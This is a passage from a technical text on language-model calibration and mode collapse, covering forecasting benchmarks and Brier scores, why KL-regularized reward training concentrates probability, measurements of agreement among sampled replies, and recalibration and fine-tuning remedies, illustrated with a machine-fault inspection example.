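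Cao and colleagues gave pretrained models with up to 72 billion parameters the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs, and had them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' log loss on the human-written continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their own continuations rose. In training, a model always predicts the next token of a human text, but when it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens. An odd token creates a context unlike the training text, which makes more odd tokens likely. If each token had a 0.1% chance of starting this process, it would start within 1,000 tokens in 63% of texts.

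Larger models are only slightly better calibrated on prose. Cao and colleagues found that calibration error was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power of −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.1, halving the error would require a model about a thousand times larger. They suggest that calibration on prose improves so slowly because prose contains so many rare words and ideas that some always appear only once in the training data.

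In theory, even a very accurate model can go wrong over long texts. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, use an earlier result that limits the gap between log loss and entropy for a text of $T$ tokens to

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\big(T \ln M + \ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $M$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\varepsilon$ the model's average error per token, measured as extra log loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an error of only one millionth, the gap can be as large as 0.16 per token for a text of 100 tokens and 0.48 for one of 1,000. These are worst cases, and actual gaps may be much smaller.

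Cao and colleagues found that the usual remedies, lowering the temperature and instruction tuning, reduced entropy but increased log loss on human text, which means the models gave lower probability to what people write. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction can in principle avoid increasing log loss, but their procedure, which looks ahead to later text, is impractical. Ahmed and Singh's sampler also looks ahead, adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be. It produced better stories, summaries and maths answers than common truncation methods, but Ahmed and Singh didn't test whether events in the texts occurred with the right frequency.

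Small errors in daily probabilities add up over a simulated scenario. Suppose a machine has a 0.3% chance of failing on any given day, and its operator stops it if the chance of a breakdown within 30 days exceeds 10%. The true chance is 1 − 0.997³⁰ = 8.6%, so the operator should let it run. If the model's scenarios give each day a 0.4% chance of failure, the total is 11.3% and the operator stops it. Truncated sampling can instead remove breakdowns from the scenarios altogether. The operator should therefore treat the share of scenarios that end in a breakdown as a forecast, and compare it with what happened to similar machines.

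### Scoring forecasts of real events

A model may have read the answers to a published test during training. Questions about events after its training avoid this problem, and they resemble real decisions more closely because nobody knew the answer when the model gave its forecast. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

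Here $p_i$ is the forecast for event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. In the inspection example, always forecasting 20% gives 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

The score combines calibration with informativeness. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard way to separate them:

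$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when that forecast was given, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate, and uncertainty is the score of always forecasting the overall rate. The earlier forecaster that gave 80 machines a 5% chance of a fault and 20 machines an 80% chance was calibrated, so its score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.07. The forecaster that gave noisy machines 8% and quiet ones 1%, when the actual rates were 40% and 0%, scores 0.051 − 0.040 + 0.160 = 0.171, which is worse than the 0.160 from always forecasting 20%.

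If the forecast is an answer's share among $N$ draws, sampling noise adds $q(1-q)/N$ to the expected score, where $q$ is the model's actual probability for that answer. At 20%, ten draws add 0.016 and 50 draws add about 0.003. If the model instead states a probability in each of $R$ runs, averaging the forecasts before scoring gives a lower score than averaging the runs' separate scores:

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_r (p_r - y)^2 = (\bar p - y)^2 + \frac{1}{R}\sum_r (p_r - \bar p)^2$$

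If two runs of a model give 10% and 30% for an event that doesn't happen, their Brier scores average 0.05, but the average forecast of 20% scores 0.04. A fair comparison between models therefore has to treat repeated runs the same way for each model.

Questions with several outcomes can be scored on a different scale. The benchmark *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses one in which a forecast that splits probability evenly over $K$ outcomes scores $1 - 1/K$. With two outcomes, that forecast scores 0.5, compared with 0.25 on the simpler scale.

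### What forecasting benchmarks show

The most recent results come from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026). Eight models estimated the probabilities of 287 events, such as central-bank decisions, product launches and football results, as of 1 July 2026. The models could search news and web pages that a filter had screened for later information. Each model stated one probability per question, so the results concern stated forecasts, not how often each answer appears in repeated draws.

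GPT-6 Astra did best, with a Brier score of about 0.173. Always forecasting 62%, the share of questions that resolved as "yes", would have scored 0.236. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate, at 0.181, but its expected calibration error was 0.110, against Astra's 0.058. Chance could account for most or all of Astra's calibration error, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected calibration error of about 0.06 with 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins.

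The forecasts depended heavily on the evidence the models had. Without search, the models gave a 60–83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged in July. Search results showed that the bank's committee had been split and that inflation was rising, and with them every model gave 30% or less. The bank raised the rate. Without search, every model also did worse than the prediction market Polymarket on 54 questions that had a price there. With search, six of the eight models came close to the market or did slightly better.

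Search can also lead every model to the same mistake. The models all gave probabilities of 72–99% that the film *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, because the industry forecasts they found were well above that. It earned $43.1 million. Sampling a model repeatedly wouldn't have revealed this error if each sample had relied on the same forecasts.

Li and colleagues tested six older models without search, giving them only the text of resolved Polymarket questions. On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the overall rate. A small Qwen model did worse than that constant forecast. Newer Claude versions were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The later questions start at the end of June 2025, before the listed training cutoffs of three of the Claude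 models, so those models may have read about some of the outcomes. The models also tended to be wrong about the same questions, which limits the benefit of averaging their forecasts.

Calibration results vary between benchmarks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, typically score 0.15–0.20 on similar questions and have an expected calibration error of about 0.03–0.05. The study concludes that models have more trouble with uncertainty than with forecasting. But in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), strong models had calibration errors of at most 0.05, and even the weaker ones were better calibrated than market prices. The questions differed, so neither result shows how well a model is calibrated in general.

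A system built around a model can do better than the model alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on three sets of ForecastBench questions. On the same sets, the best earlier language-model forecasters had scored 0.107–0.145, and superforecasters 0.074–0.115. The paper describes ForecastBench as relatively easy.

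A model can be useful even when a better forecast already exists. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared models with a calibrated external forecast on 4,974 questions. The best model scored 0.095 and the external forecast 0.076, where lower is better. A combination that gave the model more weight where it had done relatively well scored 0.073. An operator who already has fault rates for each type of machine could test whether adding the model's forecasts improves on those rates.

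## Recognising a distribution that has collapsed on one answer

When a model's output distribution has collapsed, nearly every draw gives the same answer even though the evidence leaves others open. The model's forecasts can improve on known fault rates only if they vary with the evidence. Accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem. If 20% of machines are faulty, a model that always answers "no fault" is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, which is worse than the 0.16 from always forecasting a 20% chance of a fault. The difference looks small, but it matters when someone uses the forecasts to make decisions.

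### What a collapsed forecast costs

If no draw indicates a fault, the operator puts the probability of a fault at zero and runs every machine. The average loss is then 20 per machine, twice the loss from ignoring the model and stopping them all.

When the model gives a fault zero probability, raising the loss from a fault leaves its expected loss at zero. In the table, the loss from stopping is 10 and the fault rate is 20% throughout.

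| Loss from running a faulty machine | Best action | Average loss from best action | Average loss with the collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Run | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | Stop | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | Stop | 10 | 200 |
| 10,000 | Stop | 10 | 2,000 |

In the first row, the collapsed model leads to the right action by luck. A model that had collapsed on "fault" would lead to the wrong action there and the right action in the other three rows.

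A collapsed forecast also removes the reason to look for more information. The value of perfect information is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of someone who learns the machine's condition before choosing. In the inspection example it is

$$V(p) = \min(10,\,100p) - 10p$$

since an informed operator stops only the faulty machines. At the true rate of 20%, this is 10 − 2 = 8 per machine. At a probability of zero it is 0, so an operator who trusted the model would refuse a conclusive test at any price. If the test cost 3, buying it would bring the average loss down from 20 to 3 + 2 = 5.

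Under Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can correct a forecast of exactly zero. Suppose a heat sensor sets off an alarm for 90% of faulty machines and 10% of working ones. If the operator starts with a 20% probability of a fault, an alarm raises it to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 69%. If the operator starts at zero, the probability stays at zero however many alarms go off.

A point mass is a distribution with all its probability on one answer. Calibration requires answers given a probability of 100% to be right 100% of the time, so a point mass is calibrated only where it is never wrong. If a model gives a point mass on every question, its expected calibration error for the top answer is its error rate.

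Draws can all be identical even when the model's distribution isn't a point mass. If the model gives "fault" a probability of 20%, ten draws all miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The operator needs 29 draws without a "fault" to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model gives it a probability below the threshold of 0.1, and even that doesn't show how likely a fault actually is.

### Why training on rewards concentrates probability

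Suppose 80% of the machines with certain readings are sound, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the sound machines from the faulty ones. A developer gives the model a reward of 1 for each right reply and 0 for each wrong one. On average, "sound" earns 0.8 and "faulty" earns 0.2. Because each reward depends on a single reply, the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the likelier answer.

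Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, writes the combined objective as

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, a), \qquad \text{KL}(q \,\|\, a) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{a(y)}$$

Here $a$ is the starting distribution, $q$ the new one, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. To find the best $q$, define a distribution that multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

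$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $\ln a(y)$ and substituting it into the penalty gives

$$J(q) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is never positive, so the objective reaches its maximum only at $q = p_\beta$.

If the model started out calibrated, with 0.8 for "sound" and 0.2 for "faulty", the odds at the optimum are $4\,e^{0.6/\beta}$ to 1:

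| Penalty weight β | "Sound" | "Faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.94% | 0.06% |

The operator's decision changes long before the draws become identical. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.74, "faulty" drops under 10% and the operator starts running machines that should be stopped. At $\beta = 0.3$, a hundred draws would still include about three "faulty" answers, so the distribution would look varied but lead to the wrong action.

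*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give. But the penalty rules out only an exact point mass, where one answer has all the probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the operator would still see only one "faulty" in about 1,600 draws. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues state the opposite conclusion in the title of their 2026 conference paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites. "Mode collapse" is the usual name for concentration on one or a few outputs.

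Reversing the penalty helps only partly. Using $\text{KL}(a \,\|\, q)$ punishes a model more heavily for abandoning answers it used to give. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that if the best answer's reward exceeds all others by at least $\Delta$, the other answers together get at most

$$\frac{\beta\,(1-a_{\text{best}})}{\Delta}$$

where $a_{\text{best}}$ is the best answer's starting probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the limit for "faulty" is 0.1 × 0.2/0.6 = 3.3%, and solving for the optimum gives 2.9%. This is much more than 0.06% but still well below the operator's threshold. The reward itself would have to depend on how often the model gives each answer, as in *MaD-RL* (2026), for a spread to become worth keeping.

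### When several answers are equally good

When several correct replies earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. If a model starts with 50% on one correct solution, 30% on another and 20% on wrong ones, the optimum keeps the two correct solutions at a ratio of 5 to 3. In practice, training often loses that variety, and several analyses from 2026 address why.

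Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training instead of its end point. They assume that the model chooses directly among complete answers, that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, and that each probability comes from a score through softmax. For any two answers $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

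where $A_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the current average. In the example with two correct solutions, the average reward is 0.8, so both have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. The more common solution pulls ahead although it is no better, because the model produces it more often and so reinforces it more often.

The equation supports a weaker conclusion than that of Sinha and colleagues, who call collapse inevitable under this objective and argue that a KL penalty merely opposes it. As the wrong answers disappear, both advantages shrink towards zero and the pull weakens. With a penalty in the objective, the optimum is $p_\beta$, which preserves the ratio. In a small simulation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026), ordinary reward training with any positive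 penalty kept both equally rewarded regions. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen one of the model's correct answers, collapsed whatever the penalty. Common answers are more likely to be shown to the copy, which then favours replies that resemble them.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute collapse to the direction of the divergence that standard training methods implicitly minimise. They write that, without a term that rewards randomness, the target distribution puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward, and that the penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't stop the model from settling on one good solution.

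Dymetman offers another explanation, which applies even with the penalty. A real model may be unable to represent the ideal optimum. Concentrating on one correct text is easy because the model only has to learn which token comes next at each step, whereas keeping every correct text in its original proportion requires coordinated probabilities at every branch. When $\beta$ is small, a slight gain in the share of correct replies outweighs a large loss of variety, so training favours the concentrated distribution.

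Dymetman demonstrates this with texts of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A text is correct if its last token equals its first, so 9 of the 27 possible texts are correct. The model chooses the last token without access to the first. At $\beta$ = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three texts that repeat a single token, and at 0.1 it put 97% on just one. Training with a small $\beta$ left the model at a total variation distance of about 0.67 from the ideal, although the same model could have reached about 0.37 with the best setting he found. He presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about large models.

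For the operator, these cases are less serious than the first one. A model that knows ten ways to prove a theorem and always gives the same one has lost variety but still gives a correct proof. With the machines, only one answer is true, and the reward makes the model drop the other answer even if training reaches its optimum.

### How often post-trained models give one answer

In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, the independent researcher Liu (2026) measured how often sampled replies all agree. The main test used the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, which concern common misconceptions. For each question, Liu drew ten replies from a post-trained model at temperature 1, limited them to 40 tokens and grouped them by the overlap of their letter pairs. On 40% of the questions, all ten replies fell into one group. Grouping by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning,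 raised the figure to 79%.

A comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B links this collapse to post-training. On 200 of the questions, all ten replies formed a single group 1.0% of the time for the pretrained version and 28.5% of the time for the post-trained version. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6. Part of this difference may be due to wording, because pretrained models tend to ramble, and grouping by letter-pair overlap separates rambling replies even when they give the same answer.

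The figures depend heavily on how Liu measured them. When a second model grouped the replies by mutual implication, the replies formed a single group for only 6–9% of the 200 questions, although that method also separated replies that differed only in detail. In a test on 50 questions, raising the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share of questions with a single group from 32% to 8%. One robustness check also looks wrong. Liu reports that the share rises from 28% to 55% as the overlap required to join two replies rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but a stricter requirement can only split groups, so the share should fall.

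Post-trained models differed under the same test, with single-group rates of 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model. Tulu-3 had gone through both preference training and training with rewards for verifiable answers, yet its average number of groups did not differ significantly from that of the pretrained model. In the Zephyr family, the rate rose from 0% after pretraining to 1.5% after training on example replies and 4.0% after preference training. Similarly, Nakkiran and colleagues found that, of three versions of Mistral-7B, the one with preference training was the worst calibrated. Zephyr and Tulu-3 both used a $\beta$ of 0.1 in preference training, so $\beta$ alone doesn't predict collapse. The scale of the rewards and the choice of training examples matter too. Liu tested models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so an operator with a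 larger model has to measure it separately.

Higher temperatures reduced agreement but did not eliminate it. In a test of 50 questions with five draws each, all five draws fell into a single group for 62% of questions at temperature 0.3 and 38% at 1.5. Five draws are often too few to reveal a minority answer. If a model gives its main answer 80% of the time, all five draws will agree on it about a third of the time.

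### What remains after the draws agree

Liu also reports that sampling can't separate right from wrong answers on questions where all the replies belong to one group, and that semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on them. This is true by construction, because semantic entropy is zero for every such question and a constant score can't rank answers better than chance. The empirical finding is how many questions have only one group.

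Token entropy did slightly better on them, with an AUROC of 0.603. It is the average spread of the next-token probabilities across the steps of a single reply. A small Llama model judged which answers were right, and its judgements agreed only moderately with the benchmark's reference answers. In the Zephyr family, preference training reduced token entropy by about a third, so some variation survived within replies.

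Average token entropy might help someone choose which answers to check first, but it isn't the probability of a fault. It can be high because the model's probability is split between wordings such as "the bearing is fine" and "the bearing looks fine", and it doesn't identify the answer that the model left out.

### The objection that an assistant should answer consistently

Researchers noticed the pattern well before these measurements. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a Conjecture post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, gave an early description of it in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model gave almost the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer to this question, and many of the tokens in its reply had a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the pretrained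 model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42.

Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the replies turned into nonsense before they became usefully varied. The collapse also depended on the prompt. When janus had the model imitate a Python program that generates random numbers, the distribution was relatively flat.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on a reward derived from human ratings. A correction at the top of the post says that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI hadn't trained this model with RLHF. OpenAI had described its method only as similar but slightly different. So a user can't infer from a collapsed distribution which training method caused it.

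One commenter on the post objected that the behaviour was largely intended, since an assistant should answer as well as it can rather than imitate a sample of possible worlds. If a user asks whether something is true and the model gives it an 80% probability, the model should reply "probably" every time, not "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest.

This is a good objection to judging assistants by the variety of their replies, but it doesn't make the share of draws a usable forecast. An ideal assistant would reply "probably sound" every time, and an operator who grouped those replies under "sound" would compute a fault probability of zero. The word "probably" would express the uncertainty, but it is too vague to compare with a threshold of 0.1, so the operator would have to ask for a number.

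The commenter also doubted that text-davinci-002 could behave ideally and expected it to answer "yes" every time. In that case, neither the draws nor the reply would contain the missing 20%. A model that always hedges is no better calibrated than one that never does; for example, "There is no one answer" is a poor reply to a question about whether insects exist.

### Telling harmless agreement from collapse

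Agreement among draws is harmless if the answers they agree on are correct, so the number of unanimous questions has to be compared with the number of errors on them. For one of Liu's single-group questions, "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?", all ten replies correctly gave some version of "they pass harmlessly through the digestive system". Liu advises against sampling-based uncertainty when more than 5% of questions produce a single group, a limit that even a perfectly calibrated model would exceed on any test with enough easy questions.

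An operator whose draws keep agreeing can work through these checks:

1. Sample at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, and avoid a short length limit, which can cut off the part of a reply that mentions another possibility.

2. Read some replies before grouping them. If they state a probability or another possible condition, record that separately. If the grouping rule has merged "slight wear" with "worn-out bearing", correct the rule and count again.

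3. Collect past machines for which every draw answered "sound", and count the faults among them. This is the decisive check. Any substantial share of faults means that the agreement is false confidence. If none of 29 such machines was faulty, the fault rate in that group is below the threshold of 0.1 with 95% confidence, assuming the machines are a random sample of those the operator will see.

4. Split those machines by the evidence in the prompt. In the earlier example, a unanimous "sound" would be harmless for the quiet machines, which are never faulty, but not for the noisy ones, 40% of which are.

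5. Change the evidence. Remove the vibration readings, or replace them with readings from a machine that later failed. A model that responds to evidence should become less certain in the first case and give "fault" more probability in the second. If every draw still answers "sound", the agreement doesn't come from the readings.

6. If the developer has released the pretrained version, give it the same cases with a few worked examples and compare both versions with the recorded outcomes. If its shares vary with the fault rate and the post-trained version's don't, post-training has probably removed information that the operator could use. A wider spread alone isn't enough, since the pretrained version may simply be guessing.

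The third check needs outcomes, and the operator may have very few for a new type of machine. The evidence test can still expose a model that ignores the readings, but it can't show that a model which responds to them gives the right probabilities. A unanimous "sound" therefore isn't a reason to put the chance of a fault at zero. Until outcomes are available, the fault rate of similar machines is a safer starting point.

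## Repairing or replacing a distribution that fails

When a model's forecasts of machine faults fail a test, the operator can correct the forecasts afterwards, change the prompt, train the model further or switch to a different kind of model. Correcting the forecasts requires only records of past machines, while further training also requires access to the model's weights.

Some researchers have judged these remedies by diversity, meaning how much a model's answers vary, and others by calibration. More varied answers aren't necessarily better calibrated. Suppose a collapsed model always answers "sound", and someone replaces it with a program that answers "sound" or "fault" at random with equal probability. The answers now vary as much as two options allow, but the Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.25.

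### Recalibrating on past cases

The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the score of each possible answer by a number $T$:

$$P_T(a) = \frac{\exp(z_a/T)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b/T)} = \frac{P(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b P(b)^{1/T}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the score of answer $a$ and $P(a)$ is its original probability. The arithmetic is the same as for the sampling temperature, but the user applies it to a finished list of answer probabilities and chooses $T$ from past cases. A $T$ above 1 corrects overconfidence and a $T$ below 1 corrects underconfidence, without changing which answer is most probable.

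$T$ is usually chosen to minimize the average log loss on cases with known outcomes. Suppose a model gave each of 100 past machines a 3% chance of a fault, and 15 of them were faulty. With two possible answers, temperature scaling divides the log odds by $T$. The log odds are ln(0.03/0.97) = −3.48 for the forecast and ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73 for the actual frequency, so the best $T$ is 3.48/1.73, or about 2. A forecast of 3% then becomes 15%, and the operator stops machines that they would have left running based on the raw forecast. With only 100 records, though, the true fault rate could still be anywhere from about 9% to 23%.

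In *Intern-Decision*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to a four-billion-parameter model that chooses among listed options. They fitted the temperature $T$ on separate data and tested the result on 111 hard questions with an answer key. The expected calibration error fell from 0.133 to 0.065, while the number of right answers stayed at 82.

A single number can't correct every error. With two answers, a $T$ above 1 moves every forecast towards 50%. Take the earlier forecaster that gave noisy machines an 8% chance of a fault and quiet ones 1%, when the actual rates were 40% and 0%. A $T$ of 6 would correct the 8% to 40%, but it would also raise the 1% to 32%, so the operator would stop every machine. Platt scaling avoids this by fitting two numbers, $A$ and $B$:

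$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

where $s$ is the log odds of the original forecast. With $A$ = 2 and $B$ = 4.48, the 8% becomes 40% and the 1% becomes 0.9%, and the operator stops only the noisy machines. Fitting a second number reliably takes more past cases.

No correction can recover differences between machines that are absent from the draws. If none of a machine's draws is "fault", the share is zero, and $0^{1/T}$ is zero for every $T$. Adding one imaginary draw of each answer, a common way to avoid zeros, gives all such machines the same small probability. The best the operator can do is replace the zero with the recorded fault rate among these machines. But if no machine has a "fault" draw, every machine's corrected forecast is the overall fault rate of 20%, which the operator already knew.

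Token probabilities may still contain information that the draws don't show. In the idealised case of reward training with a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that started out calibrated gave "faulty" a probability of 0.06% after training for machines with a fault rate of 20%. By the same formula, it would give 8.3% where the fault rate is 40%. Setting $T$ to 5.3 turns these probabilities back into 20% and 39%. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, so the operator would have to fit $T$ on past machines and check the result on others. Still, if the operator can read the token probabilities, this is worth trying before taking more draws.

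### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Users who can't read token probabilities can change the prompt instead. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for several responses at once, each with a numerical probability. For example, "Tell me a joke about coffee" becomes a request for five jokes and their probabilities. One version of the prompt asks for responses from the full distribution, and another asks only for responses with a probability below 10%.

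Zhang and colleagues trace collapse partly to the people who rate replies. They call the tendency to prefer familiar text typicality bias, and they model the reward for reply $y$ as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln a(y)$$

plus noise. In this formula $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real quality, $a(y)$ its probability under the pretrained model, and $\alpha$ the strength of the bias. If a developer trains on this reward with the usual penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the pretrained model, the optimum is

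$$q(y) \propto a(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The bias raises the ratio between the original probabilities of two equally good replies to the power $\gamma$, which is 1 when there is no bias. For example, if two correct and equally good solutions start at a ratio of 5 to 3 and $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 6 and the ratio becomes about 21 to 1.

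The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to judge the more probable reply more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. These estimates used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so they support the direction of the effect but don't show how strongly it sharpens a real model's distribution. Typicality bias can't explain collapse when the reward comes from an answer key, because no one rates the replies.

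The proposed remedy assumes that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. If the prompt requests a joke, the model gives the most typical joke, but if it requests a distribution, the most typical reply is a distribution, which Zhang and colleagues argue will resemble the one learned in pretraining. They tested this by asking for the name of a US state. Direct requests returned California 95% of the time and Texas nearly 5%. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution instead, the probabilities it stated, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

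In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. More capable models benefited more, and factual accuracy didn't decline. These results measure diversity and, in the test with states, similarity to a body of text, but not whether the stated probabilities are calibrated.

An operator who tries this prompt should read the stated probabilities rather than count the responses. Suppose the model gives "sound" a probability of 0.70, "slight wear" 0.12, "worn bearing" 0.10, "loose mount" 0.05 and "sensor error" 0.03. If the worn bearing and the loose mount count as faults, the stated probability of a fault is 15%. Counting responses would give two out of five, or 40%, a figure that depends mainly on how many responses the operator requested.

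The probabilities also need to cover all the possibilities. In the researchers' coffee example, the five probabilities add up to 0.47. That is reasonable for jokes, but a forecast of a machine's condition would be missing more than half of the probability. The version of the prompt that asks only for improbable responses is unsuitable for forecasting because it excludes the likely states. Even when the list is complete, its probabilities need to be tested against past machines. If they vary with the fault rate but are too high or too low, Platt scaling may be enough to correct them, whereas it could not correct the output when every draw agreed.

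### Fine-tuning on known distributions

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned models on prompts that ask for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread. The training set for this method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, had 1,988 prompts from 24 families of distributions. Both versions of the method train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged.

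With soft targets, a program lists the permitted numbers and works out the right probability for every next token. If $u$ is the text so far, the target for token $v$ is

$$q(v \mid u) = \frac{\sum_{i\,:\,y_i \text{ begins with } uv} P(y_i)}{\sum_{j\,:\,y_j \text{ begins with } u} P(y_j)}$$

where $P(y_i)$ is the probability of the complete number $y_i$. Suppose the distribution gives 12 a probability of 20%, 15 a probability of 30% and 40 a probability of 50%, and each digit is a token. The first token should then be "1" half the time and "4" half the time. After a "1", the next token should be "2" with a probability of 0.2/0.5 = 40% and "5" with 60%. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards these values.

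With hard targets, the program draws a number from the distribution and trains the model on it as ordinary text, much as in Spectrum Tuning. Each example contains only one of the possible numbers, so this version took 1,988 training steps, compared with 189 with soft targets.

Baldelli and colleagues tested 12 models from four developers, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 12 families of distributions left out of the training. For each prompt, they sorted 1,000 draws and measured the error as their average distance from where the target distribution would place them, divided by the width of the middle 90% of the target. Training with soft targets and training with hard targets each reduced the error by a median factor of two to four. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.246 to 0.097 with soft targets and 0.116 with hard ones. No sampling temperature gave the original models both as many valid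 numbers and as good a fit as the trained models.

The training takes little compute; with soft targets, the median run took under two minutes on four data-centre GPUs. The main drawback was a loss of ability, especially on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and it varied by model. On a combined score for five ability tests, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.463 to 0.332 with soft targets, while Qwen3-14B rose from 0.682 to 0.719. The researchers suspect that training on short answers without reasoning makes some models reason less afterwards.

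They also measured diversity by asking for things like a random city or animal and counting the distinct answers among 100 draws. The share of distinct answers rose for eight of the 12 models, and with soft targets Qwen3-14B's rose from 11% to 49%. But Llama-3.2-3B's share fell from 36% to 19%, even though the model became better calibrated to the named distributions. The divergence between its next-token probabilities and the known targets dropped from 2.53 to 0.81. GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied replies to general requests, but its score for useful variety fell from 3.79 to 2.18.

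"Calibration" in this work means that the model's outputs match a distribution the prompt specifies. Like verbalized rejection sampling, this gives the model no information about which machines are faulty.

An operator with many records could adapt the hard-target version by training on the machines' actual conditions, because each recorded condition is in effect one draw from the distribution for machines with similar readings. Baldelli and colleagues didn't test this use. The operator would need to stop training before the model memorised individual machines, and test it on machines left out of the training data.

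### Rewarding honest probabilities

Ordinary reward training concentrates probability because only the correctness of each reply counts. A developer can instead have the model state a confidence $q$ with its answer and include that number in the reward. For this to work, the model has to earn the most by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, or strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

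$$\mathbb{E}[(q-y)^2] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the penalty is lowest at $q = p$.

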